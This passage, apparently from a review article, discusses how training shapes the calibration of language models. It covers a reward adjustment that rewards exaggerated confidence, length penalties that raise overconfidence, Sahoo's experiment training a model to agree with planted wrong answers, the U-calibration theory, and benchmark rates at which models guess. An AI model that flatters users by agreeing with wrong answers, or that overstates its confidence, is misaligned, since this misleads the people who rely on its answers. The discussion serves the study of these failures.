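Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the calibration gap on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. If r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of such scores and x is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the model receives

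r + 2(r − m)(x − 0.5).

Confidence now raises the reward only on responses that score above average. But the formula is linear in the stated confidence x, so the model does best by reporting 1 if it expects to beat the average and 0 if it doesn't. The formula therefore rewards exaggeration, as does a penalty equal to the unsquared distance between confidence and score. It still reduced the calibration gap in tests, perhaps because the models were so overconfident at the start that any pressure to lower their confidence on poor answers helped.

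Correcting one bias in a reward can also distort a model's confidence. Reward models tend to favour long responses, and developers commonly correct this by deducting points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reward model and three sizes of length penalty, with four runs for each. Going from no penalty to the largest one shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, and accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their pre-training-run levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

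Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. The penalty caused no significant change in how often the trained model gave in to users. An increase might have been expected because, in a separate sample of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

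They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere. To find out, a developer has to sample responses from the trained model and measure other traits, including confidence. The same check makes sense after any attempt to remove a bonus for agreement.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) is the most direct test of whether credit for agreement itself damages calibration, and despite its title, it found no clear effect. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Accuracy was 55.6% before and 54.9% after.

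The training may have been too weak. It lasted 750 steps under a KL penalty, and the main results do not include how often the trained model agreed with wrong answers. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters, while the reward depended on written replies. A model could learn to agree in writing without changing those probabilities much.

The paper offers some evidence that an error in the level of confidence is easy to repair. After a correction fitted on 200 questions, the calibration gap on the remaining 800 fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the agreement-trained model and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original. The original ended with the larger gap despite never being trained on the sycophantic reward, which weakens Sahoo's claim that the remaining 0.042 is a lasting effect of that reward. Sahoo bases the claim on a comparison with a third version, trained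 on correct trivia answers, which ended at 0.037.

### When users have different thresholds

A cut-off learned in training suits one set of rewards, but a stated confidence lets each user apply their own threshold. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies what a forecaster must get right when it has no information about the people who will use its forecasts.

A good Brier score doesn't show that a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose an event happens half the time. A forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time has an average Brier penalty of 0.20. One who always says 50% has a worse penalty, 0.25, even though the 50% forecasts are calibrated and the first forecaster is overconfident.

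Suppose a user must bet for or against each event. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. This user should bet for the event whenever its probability is above 10%. Always betting for the event earns an average of 0.40 per round. Following the forecasts earns only 0.30, because after a forecast of 0% the event still happens one time in five, and the user loses 0.9 each time.

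If the same forecaster gave forecasts of 20% and 80% instead, it would be calibrated, and this user would bet on the event every time and earn 0.40. Users with thresholds between 20% and 80% would act as before. The new forecasts contain no more information than the old ones, but no user would lose by relying on them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A user whose gains and losses never exceed 1 loses at most four times the calibration gap per decision by following the forecasts instead of always acting on the event's overall frequency. The limit is loose. In the example, the gap is 0.2, so the limit is 0.8, while the actual loss is 0.1.

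The Brier score could miss this because it averages evenly over thresholds, just as correctness minus the Brier penalty, as shown earlier, averages an abstention reward evenly over all targets. A forecaster can do badly at a threshold of 10% and still have a good average if it does well at most others. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define a stricter measure, the loss of the worst-off user, and show that testing one threshold at a time estimates it to within a factor of two. For a developer, this means checking a model's confidence at many thresholds and looking at the worst result as well as the average.

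The guarantee is modest because it only compares a user of the forecasts with somebody who ignores them. A forecaster who said 50% every time would satisfy it without helping anyone. Calibration makes confidence safe to act on, but to be useful, a forecaster must also assign higher confidence to outcomes that are more likely.

It also covers yes-or-no events, such as whether a given answer is right. With three or more possible outcomes, a forecaster can be calibrated on each outcome separately and still mislead some users. This matters for deciding whether to defer, which depends on the probabilities of two answers at once.

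### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that never admits ignorance scores close to 100%.

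According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a drop from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, so the newer Astra guesses somewhat more often. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

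A low rate doesn't prove that a model reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The benchmark's net score accounts for this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it was wrong on 22% of the questions and declined or half-answered the other 10%. Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

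Whether Fable 5.1 or Carbon is better depends on the user's threshold, which is how likely an answer must be to be right for the user to prefer it to an abstention. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does less than 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That corresponds to a threshold of about 35% or lower. Carbon is better for users with a higher threshold.

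The rates do not show why a model guesses. It might be overconfident, or it might be well calibrated but have learned from a binary reward to guess at any level of confidence. Comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy would help distinguish the two, provided the stated confidence is still usable after training.
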